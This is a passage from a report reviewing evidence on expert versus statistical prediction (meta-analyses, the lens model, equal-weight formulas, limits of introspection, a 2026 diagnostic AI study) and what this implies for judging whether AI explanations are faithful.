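The next large review, published in 2006 by the psychologist Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues, was a meta-analysis of 67 studies of mental health practitioners, drawn from 56 years of research. In the strictest set, which supplied 48 effect sizes, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than clinical ones. If that is a proportional increase, a formula would be right about 68 times in 100 where a therapist was right 60 times. Recht reports that 52% of the 48 results favoured statistics, 38% showed comparable performance and 10% favoured clinicians. The size of the advantage depended on the type of prediction, the setting, the type of formula, and how much information the clinicians and formulas each had.

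*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts and formulas predicted how applicants would do in jobs and education. The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and often had more information than the formula used. The paper compared the validity of the predictions, which here means their correlation with what later happened.

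When researchers fit an equation to one group of people, it partly fits chance patterns in that group, so it usually predicts less accurately for the next group. Kuncel and colleagues therefore gave two corrected estimates for the formulas. The first assumes that the weights are as good as weights calculated from the whole population. The second, more severe correction assumes that an organisation takes the weights from one sample and applies them unchanged to new people.

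| Outcome | Formula, population estimate | Formula, new sample | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .40 | .28 |
| Job advancement | .42 | .36 | .36 |
| Performance in job training | .31 | .31 | .16 |
| Academic grades | .58 | .56 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | .47 | .46 | .46 |

For job performance, the formula's predictions had a correlation of .44 with the actual results, against .28 for the experts'. Kuncel and colleagues describe this as an improvement of more than 50%, and even the more conservative estimate of .40 is more than 40% higher than the experts' figure. Both methods left most of the variation in performance unexplained, though. Squaring the correlations shows that the formula accounted for about 19% of it and the experts for about 8%.

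For job advancement, the formula no longer beats the experts in the new-sample estimate. When someone reports that a formula beat experts, it is therefore worth checking whether the formula was tested on people whose data weren't used to build it.

The "other academic outcomes" were faculty evaluations, comprehensive exam performance and degree completion. The two methods were almost equal on these outcomes under either estimate, which is the review's best result for experts. But the experts' average comes from only 161 students in three samples. Most of the apparent tie is due to one of these samples, a 1964 study of 38 graduate students in which faculty ratings had a validity of .74 and the formula had .54. Without those students, the experts' average would fall to about .38, while the formula's would barely change.

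The review's other results also rest on fairly little data. The training result, for example, comes from two samples with 188 people in total. Kuncel and colleagues also acknowledge that unpublished studies could have changed the results, and they expect any such bias to have favoured the formulas.

More recent research on criminal behaviour, the subject Burgess began with, points the same way. Many people who assess offenders now use risk assessment tools that score a set list of factors. The tools had a good reputation, but the quality of the evidence behind it was unclear, so Viljoen led a review of nine earlier reviews. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) followed with a preregistered meta-analysis of 31 studies that directly compared the tools with unstructured judgment, covering 45,673 judgments of risk. Total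 scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgment did, even after the researchers accounted for the studies' risk of bias.

### Doctors against diagnostic rules

Most of this evidence concerns predictions of what people will do. A doctor judging an explanation of a sepsis alert draws on a different skill, identifying what is wrong with a patient now, and experts have a much better record at this.

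*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies that compared doctors with rules for diagnosing 13 conditions. Typical rules are the Wells scores, which add up points for signs of a blood clot in a leg or lung, and the Ottawa ankle rules, which help decide who needs an X-ray. The studies had to test both methods on the same patients, at about the same point in their care, against an objective reference such as a scan.

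Sanders and colleagues looked at how many patients each method classified as free of the disease, since these patients might avoid further tests, and how many of those patients actually had the disease. They used these two measures instead of a single accuracy score. A good method would clear many patients and miss few cases of disease.

The review contains 41 direct comparisons between a rule and a clinician's judgment. (Another five compare a rule on its own with a clinician who could also see the rule's result.) Sorting the 41 by both measures gives this tally, some of it by subtraction from the totals that the review reports:

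| Result | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| About equal on both measures | 16 |
| Rule better on one, equal on the other | 7 |
| Clinician better on one, equal on the other | 13 |
| Each better on one | 4 |
| Clinician better on both | 1 |
| Rule better on both | 0 |

Clinicians did better than the rules twice as often as they did worse. Sanders and colleagues conclude that the rules were "rarely superior to clinical judgment" and note that this contrasts with the earlier reviews.

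The evidence has serious weaknesses. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. In many studies, researchers calculated the rule's result afterwards, possibly knowing who had turned out to have the disease, which would tend to favour the rule. But many clinicians filled in a structured form as they examined the patient, which favoured them because such forms can improve diagnosis. Researchers in about half of the studies did not report how experienced the clinicians were. Sanders and colleagues cite evidence that experience improves diagnostic accuracy, contrary to the pattern in Grove's meta-analysis.

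The ankle results show that a comparison can depend heavily on how the study asks for the doctor's judgment. In two of the three ankle studies, the Ottawa rules flagged more patients than the doctors did, which made the doctors look more efficient. But in a large randomised trial, 79% of patients had an X-ray when doctors followed the rules, compared with 99.6% when doctors decided for themselves. In one of the two studies that favoured the doctors, they probably knew that every patient would have an X-ray anyway, and in the other they could order one whenever they liked, so saying "no fracture" had no consequences for them. A doctor who will have to send the patient home based on that opinion may well be more cautious.

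### Why the reviews disagree

The reviews conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Almost half of the studies in Grove and colleagues' meta-analysis were ties, and ties were also the most common result for diagnosis. The reviews differ in the remaining studies, where formulas won 63 to eight in one review and clinicians won 14 to seven in the other. At least three differences between the reviews could explain this.

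One difference is whether the outcome has already happened. A parole board predicting whether someone will reoffend is judging future events, and an interview may reveal very little about them. When a doctor examines an ankle, it is already either broken or not, and the doctor can press on the bone, watch the patient walk, and notice signs that the rule doesn't include. Some rules also include the doctor's judgment. The Wells score for a clot in the lung adds points if the doctor thinks another diagnosis is less likely, so comparing the score with the doctor's opinion partly compares that opinion with itself.

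The second difference is the threshold, meaning how much suspicion it takes to flag a patient. Sanders and colleagues think that this is the most likely reason for the trade-offs in their results. Suppose that 1,000 patients come in with a swollen leg and 100 of them have a clot. A cautious rule and a less cautious clinician might do as follows:

| | Patients cleared | Clots missed | Healthy patients flagged | Correct overall |
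|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 400 | 2 | 502 | 49.6% |
| Clinician | 600 | 12 | 312 | 67.6% |

The rule finds ten more clots than the clinician but leads to 190 more unnecessary scans, or 19 for each extra clot. Many hospitals would accept that trade-off, but a review that used overall hit rates would rate the clinician as clearly better. Raising the rule's threshold might also make its results identical to the clinician's. In that case, the two are equally good at distinguishing patients with clots from those without, and differ only in their threshold for ordering a scan.

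Statistical testing can hide this kind of trade-off. Sanders and colleagues used significance tests to decide whether two results differed. Because missed diagnoses are rare, a study with a few hundred patients will often fail to detect a real difference in how many each method misses. It can much more easily detect a difference in how many patients each method clears. A cautious rule would then appear to miss about as many cases as the clinician while flagging more healthy people. Ten of the 41 comparisons have this pattern, and the table above counts them all in the clinician's favour, though some may really be trade-offs.

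Third, the reviews included different kinds of studies. Sanders and colleagues only included studies that tested the rule on different patients from those used to develop it. Testing on new people can remove a formula's advantage. In Kuncel and colleagues' results for job advancement, the formula's validity drops from .50 with no correction to .36 in a new sample, level with the experts. Sanders and colleagues also left out most of the studies from an earlier review of appendicitis, which had found that statistical tools were better than doctors at recognising patients who didn't have it. They excluded these studies because the tools and the doctors had assessed different patients, or the same patients at different times.

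Neither the diagnostic studies nor the rest of the record is a reason to dismiss the other. A formula will probably match an expert at predicting future behaviour, and may well do better. At bedside diagnosis, doctors and simple rules have performed similarly, and which is better depends on which mistakes matter more. A sepsis alert falls between the two, because it concerns an illness that may already be under way but that the doctor cannot yet confirm.

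### Experts and AI in 2026

Simple formulas are no longer the strongest competitor to experts. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO. The system simulates a panel of clinical experts, according to Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026). In its announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI presents the results as a step towards AI that surpasses doctors at medicine.

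The study used 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The AI and the physicians each worked through simulated cases in stages, asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis. The AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and the internet. On more typical cases from emergency departments, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

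This gap is far larger than in most of the older studies, and the task was harder. MAI-DxO had to decide what to ask and then name a disease without a short list to choose from, whereas Burgess's formula was given 21 factors from a file and chose between two outcomes. Kuncel and colleagues, summarising the earlier research, say that people are good at gathering information and worse at combining it. In this simulation the AI did both better than the physicians.

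The size of the gap depends partly on the physicians' working conditions. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reported that in an earlier version of the study, the AI scored 85% and a panel of 21 doctors scored 19.9%. Those doctors could not use search engines, textbooks or colleagues. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that in the 2026 study, physicians scored 36% with reference materials and 22% without them. The physicians in the study were generalists, and the same article relays TechCrunch's criticism that in a real hospital specialists or a team would handle cases this difficult. The 36% is therefore a fair measure of generalists with reference materials, but it probably understates what a hospital could do.

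A simulated case also differs from a real patient in that somebody has already done the examination and put the findings into words. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish any effect on patients' outcomes. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. None of this makes it likely that the generalists would have outperformed the AI on these cases. On written cases with a definite answer, the best AI is now much more accurate than a typical doctor.

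## Why formulas beat experts, and how well experts know their own reasons

We can't tell what experts get wrong just by counting how often formulas beat them. A doctor might give some signs too much weight, or might have sensible priorities but apply them inconsistently from patient to patient. The difference matters to anyone who judges AI explanations against doctors' reasons, because an inconsistent doctor's reasons may be sounder than their predictions.

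### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured a person making a judgment as looking at a hidden fact through a lens of cues. A doctor cannot see whether a patient will develop sepsis, but can measure procalcitonin, breathing rate and blood pressure, each of which is related to the outcome. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, credit Brunswik's student Hammond with pioneering the use of this "lens model" to study clinical judgment and with introducing its equation.

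To use the equation, a researcher needs a set of cases, say 100 patients, with the cues, the doctor's rating of each patient's risk, and what eventually happened. The researcher then fits two weighted sums to the same cues. One predicts the outcomes, which gives the best linear weights. The other predicts the doctor's ratings, which gives the weights the doctor appears to use. The doctor's accuracy then breaks down as follows:

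achievement = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Achievement and the four lettered terms are all correlations, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

- Achievement is the correlation between the doctor's ratings and the outcomes.
- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if the doctor weights the cues much as the best formula does.
- Re is how closely the best formula's predictions follow the outcomes, so it measures how predictable the outcome is from these cues.
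- Rs is how closely the doctor's ratings follow the doctor's own formula, which researchers treat as consistency.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is above zero if the doctor tends to depart from their usual weights in the right direction, perhaps because of a sign that nobody recorded.

(Kuncel and colleagues give a helpful account of the model but swap G and Rs in one sentence, where they attribute poor weighting to Rs and unreliability to G.)

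"Consistency" is a slightly imprecise name for Rs. A doctor who always ignores breathing rate unless blood pressure is low is perfectly consistent, but a weighted sum can't reproduce that rule exactly, so Rs would be below 1.

Suppose that G is 0.8, Re is 0.7, Rs is 0.8 and C is 0.

| | Calculation | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Formula copied from the expert | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.56 |
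| Best linear formula | 0.7 | 0.70 |

The copied formula uses only the expert's own weights. It does better than the expert only because it applies them the same way every time, which makes Rs equal to 1. In this example, inconsistency lowers the expert's accuracy by 0.11, and imperfect weights lower it by another 0.14.

Special insight could make up the difference, but the expert would need a lot of it. C would have to be about 0.26 for the expert to match the copied formula, and about 0.59 to match the best one.

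### What the lens studies found

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, averaged these quantities over 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. (The published version, from 2008, has 249 tasks.) Here are their averages beside the worked example. The figures marked "about" are approximate because they come from putting the averages into the equation.

| | Example | All 259 tasks | Tasks with no chance to learn | Tasks with expert judges |
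|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Re | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Rs | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| C | 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Achievement | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.44 | about 0.48 |
| Copied formula | 0.56 | 0.64 | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |

The example is fairly realistic. Across all the tasks, the judges reached 0.55, formulas copied from them would reach 0.64, and the best linear formulas reached 0.79. The last figure is somewhat inflated because it measures how well the formulas fit the cases used to build them.

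Most of the tasks were laboratory experiments, often with two or three cues and many rounds of practice, so the experts' column is more relevant to a hospital. On its averages, the experts' main problem is how they weight the cues, whereas the usual account is that experts have good policies but apply them erratically. Perfect consistency would gain them only about 0.02 overall, because they would also lose whatever they gain from departing from their usual weights. Moving from their weights to the best ones would then add another 0.24.

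Novices had a higher G (0.83), but that doesn't mean they have better weights, because the experts faced less predictable tasks. After Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for this, experts and novices matched the best weights about equally well, and experts were better only in being more consistent. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, also found little difference in accuracy, with average achievement of 0.37 for experts and 0.40 for students.

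Kaufmann and colleagues reviewed 49 tasks in which judges received no feedback, a condition they argue is closer to professional life. The judges' average achievement was 0.39, or 0.45 after correction for measurement error and similar problems. Formulas copied from the judges improved on them by 0.07 overall, with differences of 0.12 in education, 0.01 in medicine and −0.03 in business.

They also report a much larger improvement of 0.23 from corrected figures, but they get it by subtracting the judges' uncorrected 0.39 from the copied formulas' corrected 0.62. If both are corrected, the improvement is 0.17.

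Researchers disagree about how much experts know that a linear formula misses. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a consistent finding that only the linear part of people's judgments is related to the outcome. But Karelaia and Hogarth's average C of 0.17 for experts is not negligible. C was also higher when judges had to find the cues themselves (0.13) than when researchers supplied them (0.03), which suggests that judges were noticing things the researchers hadn't recorded. The low overall average of 0.05 rests partly on an assumption, because Karelaia and Hogarth counted C as zero for the many experimental papers that gave no value.

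### Copying the expert

The idea of replacing experts with formulas that model their own judgments is older than the lens equation. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, traces it to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, about how a corn show judge thinks.

The copies usually predict more accurately than the people they copy. In one study that Dawes describes, 29 clinical psychologists used personality test scores to predict whether patients would be diagnosed with neurosis or psychosis, and 26 of them were less accurate than their copies. In another, students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades, and every one of them did worse than their copy.

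Dawes knew of one published exception. Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios. The officers were right 74% of the time and their copies 72%, while a single ratio, assets to liabilities, was right 80% of the time. But some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when another researcher rescaled them, 72% of the copies beat their officers. Whether the copies win can therefore depend on how the cues are scaled.

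A formula can reproduce an expert's judgments without describing the mental process behind them. The psychologist Paul Hoffman called such formulas "paramorphic". A formula that multiplies five ratios by five weights can match a loan officer's judgments even if the officer never did that arithmetic. Similarly, LIME imitates an AI model with a short linear formula, which may not describe how the model works.

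### Equal weights and the choice of reasons

Dawes then asked whether the copies won because they captured the experts' wisdom. To find out, he and a colleague, Corrigan, built formulas with random weights. They put the cues on a common scale, decided in advance whether each one should count for or against the outcome, and picked the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each study. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. These are the average correlations with the outcome:

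| Prediction | Judges | Copies of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

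Random weights did about as well as the experts' own weights or better, and equal weights did better still. Equal weights also beat fitted weights in three of the four rows, because weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance. Dawes suggests that fitted weights need at least 15 or 20 cases per cue to be the better choice.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the two rows on grades use the same 90 students, and the admissions committee's 0.19 comes from only 23. Fitted weights were also clearly best for the psychiatric diagnoses, which covered 861 patients. In *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) explain that equal weights can do better than fitted weights when the errors in estimating the weights are larger than the true differences in importance between the cues. This is less likely with the large datasets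 behind many modern AI models.

Equal weights do well because quite different weights often lead to similar predictions, which researchers call a flat maximum. Take two cues, X and Y, on the same scale. One doctor counts X twice as much as Y, and another counts Y twice as much as X:

first doctor's rating = 2X + Y

second doctor's rating = X + 2Y

If X and Y are unrelated, the doctors' ratings have a correlation of 0.80. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, as two signs of the same illness easily could, the correlation between the ratings rises to 0.93. The doctors would rank patients in nearly the same order even though they disagree about which sign matters more.

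Predicting sepsis well therefore doesn't show that a doctor has ranked the signs correctly, because another ranking might have predicted just as well. The same is true of AI models that predict equally well for different reasons. An accurate model may rank the signs differently from an accurate doctor, and a correct explanation of the model would then differ from the doctor's.

The flat maximum applies only to the sizes of the weights, not their direction, so a formula that treats low blood pressure as reassuring will still do badly. The formula also needs useful cues, which somebody has to choose. Dawes thinks experts excel at choosing them, and cites a study of Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, in which pathologists identified relevant features of patients' biopsies but combined them poorly. They rated each feature and also gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had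 almost no relationship with how long the 193 patients lived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' ratings of the separate features predicted survival modestly.

This suggests that evaluators should trust experts more on which inputs matter, and in which direction, than on how those inputs rank. A measure such as top-k overlap with matching signs uses the judgments experts are good at. With rank correlation, an explanation also scores higher for matching the experts' order, even though their accuracy is little evidence that the order is right.

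### Broken legs

In Paul Meehl's best-known example of what a formula can miss, Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, so a statistical table gives a 90% chance that he will go this Friday. But Glotz has just broken his leg, and anyone who knows this will put the chance near zero.

Meehl accepted that experts can notice such things but, as Recht explains, argued that we should still count how often experts are right when they say a case is different. Dawes, Faust and Meehl report that in the few settings where researchers had let people adjust a formula's prediction, the people did worse than the formula alone. In one experiment, participants had to pick past winners of a baseball award and learned that the candidate whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who didn't, apparently because they followed the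 rule less often.

Experts may also see broken-leg exceptions where there are none. The psychology department at the University of Oregon once screened out applicants with low grades and test scores. Dawes secretly sent the admissions committee some of these applicants who seemed to have a special strength. His colleagues didn't notice. None of the applicants was rated highly enough to have a chance of admission, because there was always someone with better scores and a comparable strength.

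Real broken-leg exceptions do occur, especially in medicine. In a 1989 study, a critical care doctor who had examined the patients made better predictions than APACHE-II, a scoring system for intensive care. Its successor, APACHE-III, later predicted who would survive to leave hospital better than doctors did. Designers can add a common exception to a formula as another cue, but a rare one may never appear in the data often enough to be included.

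The Glotz case is also a simple example of a faithful but implausible explanation. "Because it is Friday" accurately describes how the table made its prediction, but a friend who knew about the broken leg would reject it.

### How the scoring favours formulas

Recht argues that the rules of these contests make statistical methods win almost by definition. Suppose 100 patients have identical recorded data and 30 of them develop sepsis. A formula and a doctor each give every patient a probability of sepsis, and the researcher scores each prediction by its squared distance from the outcome (1 for sepsis, 0 for no sepsis), so lower scores are better.

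If every patient gets the same number, the best choice is 0.30, the group's rate, which gives an average score of 0.21. A formula based on similar past patients would predict a number close to 0.30. If a doctor instead gives half of the patients 0.5 and the other half 0.1, with no basis for the difference, the doctor's average score is 0.25, which is worse.

Recht proves a more general version, which assumes that predictions are judged by their average score and that the expert and the formula must use the same data. Whatever the scoring rule, the best prediction for a person then depends only on how often the outcome occurs among people with the same data, and finding that rate is a statistical task.

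The word "almost" is needed because the formula has to estimate the rate from past patients, and the rate can change. The result also fails if the doctor has information that isn't in the data. Suppose the 50 patients the doctor rated 0.5 include 25 with sepsis, and the 50 rated 0.1 include five. The doctor's score is then 0.17, which is better than the formula's.

Recht's argument explains why an ideal formula should do at least as well as an expert in a fair comparison. The lens model and the flat maximum help explain why crude formulas, such as Burgess's tally of parole factors, were good enough.

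Recht also objects to treating the average score as decisive. Doctors and trial judges often consider benefits that the score leaves out, and the person affected by a decision cares more about their own case than about the average.

### When experts know something extra

An expert can lose to a formula overall and still have information the formula lacks. Alur and colleagues (2023) devised a test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. They pair patients whose recorded data are identical or nearly identical, randomly swap the doctor's predictions within pairs, and check whether accuracy falls. If the doctor has no information beyond the recorded data, swapping should make no difference on average. In the example with 100 patients, fully shuffling the informed doctor's predictions would worsen the score from 0.17 to about 0.25.

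They applied the test to emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with bleeding in the gut. The decisions seemed to draw on information that was missing from a standard screening score, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. A hospital that replaced the doctors with the score would lose that information. The test can't identify what the information is, so it can't show whether the doctors could put it into words.

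Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked more broadly when anyone should trust an expert's intuition. They came from opposing research traditions. Daniel Kahneman was known for research on errors in judgment, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single workable plan without comparing options. They agreed that the environment must contain reliable cues to what will happen, and that the expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. An expert's confidence cannot substitute for either condition.

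These conditions help explain the mixed record in the previous section. An emergency doctor who examines an ankle can often find out from an X-ray within the hour whether it was broken. A parole board may wait years for an outcome, and it never learns what a prisoner it refused to release would have done.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and his predictions came true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and gave them the disease.

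Doctors who judge explanations of AI outputs are in an even worse position to learn. They may find out whether the patient had sepsis, but they rarely find out whether the explanation described what the model did. Years of practice could make them better at medicine without making them better at recognising a faithful explanation.

### Stated reasons and inferred reasons

Kahneman and Klein's best example of skilled intuition is a group of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive. When researchers asked how they did it, the nurses at first couldn't say. The researchers had to take them through specific cases to identify the cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. If an evaluator had scored an AI explanation against a quick list of these nurses' reasons, the list would have left out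 much of what made them good at spotting infections.

The lens model provides a way to measure this gap. A researcher infers a judge's weights from their ratings of many cases, and then asks the judge to divide 100 points among the cues according to importance. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed such studies in 1971 and found a common error. People overestimated how much they relied on minor cues and underestimated how much they relied on a few major ones. A doctor might do this, for example:

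| | Procalcitonin | Breathing rate | Blood pressure | Age | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights the doctor states | 35 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Weights inferred from the doctor's ratings | 65 | 20 | 10 | 3 | 2 |

The doctor describes a balanced assessment but relies mostly on one blood test, procalcitonin. An explanation that attributed an AI model's output almost entirely to procalcitonin would seem crude to this doctor, even though it would describe the doctor's own behavior well.

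Experienced doctors show the same gap. In 1986, Kirwan and colleagues published a study titled *Inability of rheumatologists to describe their true policies for assessing rheumatoid arthritis*.

However, inferred weights can also be wrong. When cues are correlated, many sets of weights fit the ratings about equally well, so the analysis may select the wrong set. In the example above, if the cues were uncorrelated and on a common scale, ratings based on the doctor's stated weights would still correlate at 0.89 with ratings based on the inferred weights. A researcher could call this poor insight because the weights differ, or good insight because the ratings are so similar.

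In two papers from 1989 and 1992, Reilly and Doherty showed people the inferred weights of several people, including their own, and asked them to pick out their own. People did this far better than chance, even though earlier studies had found that people were bad at stating their weights. Some of what looks like a lack of self-knowledge may therefore be difficulty in turning a policy into numbers. This suggests that evaluators may capture more of what experts know by asking them to choose between explanations than by asking them to write one, although recognising one's own policy is different from recognising a model's.

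### Telling more than we can know

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. They argued that when people explain a judgment, they mostly apply general theories about what would plausibly cause it.

In one of their studies, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

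Another experiment is closer to expert judgment. Participants read a file about a woman applying for a job and rated her on several qualities. The researchers varied details in the file, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee during an interview, to measure how much each detail affected the ratings. Participants then said how much each detail had influenced them. For most of the ratings, their answers bore little relation to the measured effects. But they closely matched the guesses of other people who had not seen the file and were only asked how such details might influence someone. The exception was the rating of intelligence, for which both groups were accurate.

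In this report's terms, the participants' explanations of themselves were plausible but often unfaithful. When they were faithful, this may have been because the common theory happened to be true. The same could apply to a doctor who gives textbook reasons for a diagnosis.

Critics have found weaknesses in this work. Smith and Miller pointed out in 1978 that the researchers could measure the effect of the spilled coffee by comparing groups, but each participant saw only one version of the file and had nothing to compare it with. Newell and Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers may have been right to deny that position influenced them. If they looked at the stockings from left to right and tended to favour the latest pair, the immediate cause was the order in which they looked, but the researchers had asked about position.

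Ericsson and Simon gave a more constructive reply in 1980, arguing that people can report quite accurately what they are attending to while they work on a problem, but that reports become unreliable when someone asks them for reasons afterwards or about things they never attended to. A radiologist who thinks aloud while reading an X-ray should therefore be a better source than one who fills in a questionnaire the next day. Many evaluations of AI explanations use something closer to the questionnaire, and some ask experts what would matter in general, without showing them a particular case.

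There is good evidence that people can sincerely give reasons that had little effect on them, so an expert's stated reasons may not be the ones the expert used. Nisbett and Wilson's strongest claim, that people have almost no access to their own reasoning, goes further than the evidence.

### Experts disagree about reasons

Experts often have different reasons for their judgments, so an evaluator can't assume that averaging their self-descriptions will cancel out the errors. In a 1968 study by Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer, nine radiologists judged whether stomach ulcers were malignant from descriptions that listed seven signs. A weighted sum of the signs reproduced each radiologist's ratings well, but the radiologists used different weights and often disagreed about the same ulcer.

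This is also a problem outside the laboratory. Kirwan and colleagues (1990) note that medical practice often varies systematically. They doubt that errors of observation can explain all of this variation, and attribute some of it to differences in how doctors weigh what they observe.

Experts don't fully agree with themselves either. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a review of professionals who judged the same cases twice, in which the average correlation between the two sets of judgments was 0.78 overall and 0.73 in medicine. Experts' inconsistency, as well as their differences of opinion, may therefore limit how high agreement scores can go.

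The flat maximum makes disagreement about reasons easy to miss. The two doctors with opposite priorities, whose ratings correlated at up to 0.93, would look like a reliable panel to anyone who checked only their predictions. But an explanation that ranked X above Y would agree with one doctor and contradict the other. An evaluator therefore needs to measure agreement about reasons directly rather than infer it from agreement about diagnoses. Researchers did this when they compared the regions that radiologists outlined on chest X-rays.

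### What experts say and what they do

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, studied what can happen when developers build and test AI on experts' stated knowledge. They followed managers at a large US hospital who were considering five AI tools for radiology. All five had high accuracy scores, measured against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them.

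The researchers explain this by distinguishing "know-what" from "know-how". A label such as "malignant" records an expert's conclusion, or know-what, but not how uncertain it may have been. Experts deal with that uncertainty in their daily work through know-how, the practical methods they use to reach and check a judgment. The labels didn't include this know-how, so a tool could match them closely and still fall short of what radiologists do.

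Lebovitz and colleagues studied the accuracy of predictions, but the problem is probably worse for explanations. Doctors can sometimes check a diagnosis against a later biopsy. But when a radiologist outlines the part of an image that matters, or ticks five important inputs on a form, usually no later result can show whether those were the reasons behind the diagnosis.

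## What expert agreement can show about faithfulness

When developers report that doctors agreed with an explanation, readers may conclude that the explanation is faithful. Experts' mixed record at prediction is a fairly weak reason to doubt this. There is a better reason, which would hold even if experts never made a mistake.

### The argument from the prediction record

A critic of expert agreement could argue as follows:

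1. In most direct comparisons, simple formulas have predicted at least as accurately as experts.
2. Experts therefore have a poor grasp of which cues matter.
3. Expert agreement uses experts' views about which cues matter as its reference answer.
4. A score is only as good as its reference answer.
5. Expert agreement is therefore a poor test of an explanation.

The second step doesn't follow from the first. To predict well, a person has to choose relevant cues, know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and combine them well every time. When formulas predict better than experts, that mostly shows that experts combine cues badly. Pathologists' ratings of separate features of Hodgkin's disease helped predict survival once a formula combined them, and formulas that give sensible cues equal weight often beat human judges. If experts usually picked irrelevant cues, the formulas built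 from those cues would have failed too.

A narrower version of the second step survives, because experts are less reliable on how the cues rank than on which ones matter.

But even the narrower version is about patients, whereas faithfulness is about the model. A model could learn to copy one bad doctor exactly, mistakes included. The doctor's predictions would be poor, but the doctor's actual reasons would be an excellent guide to the model's. An expert's reasons are a good reference answer for a model when they are similar to the model's reasons, and the expert's prediction record doesn't measure that similarity.

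### Why a perfect expert would not be enough

Now take a doctor who knows every cue for sepsis and exactly how much each one matters. There is still a problem:

1. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes what produced the model's output.
2. Two models can give the same output for the same patient while relying on different cues.
3. A doctor who sees only the patient's data, the output and the explanation sees the same screen in both cases, and so gives the same verdict.
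4. An explanation that names one model's cues is unfaithful to the other model.
5. The doctor's verdict therefore can't establish that the explanation is faithful.

This argument makes no assumption about how much medicine the doctor knows, so learning more medicine doesn't help.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, because anyone who understood the model would not need the explanation. For similar reasons, they say, nobody can supply correct answers for scoring faithfulness. They also say evaluators should not use human answers to the task itself, because an explanation method should work on a model's wrong predictions too, and people's views about what the model should have done don't show why it went wrong.

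Their first claim is slightly too broad. A researcher can understand a small model completely and use it to test an explanation method intended for larger ones. An engineer can also run experiments on a model without understanding all of it. But the physician reading the sepsis screen has done neither, so the claim holds for the usual kind of expert review.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, show how much a plausibility score can change while a model's predictions stay the same. They trained a simple linear model to recognise handwritten digits. In such a model, each pixel's contribution to a digit's score is the pixel's value times its weight, so the explanation comes directly from the model's own arithmetic. The explanations had a hit rate of 100%, which here meant that the pixel with the largest contribution always lay inside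 a box around the digit.

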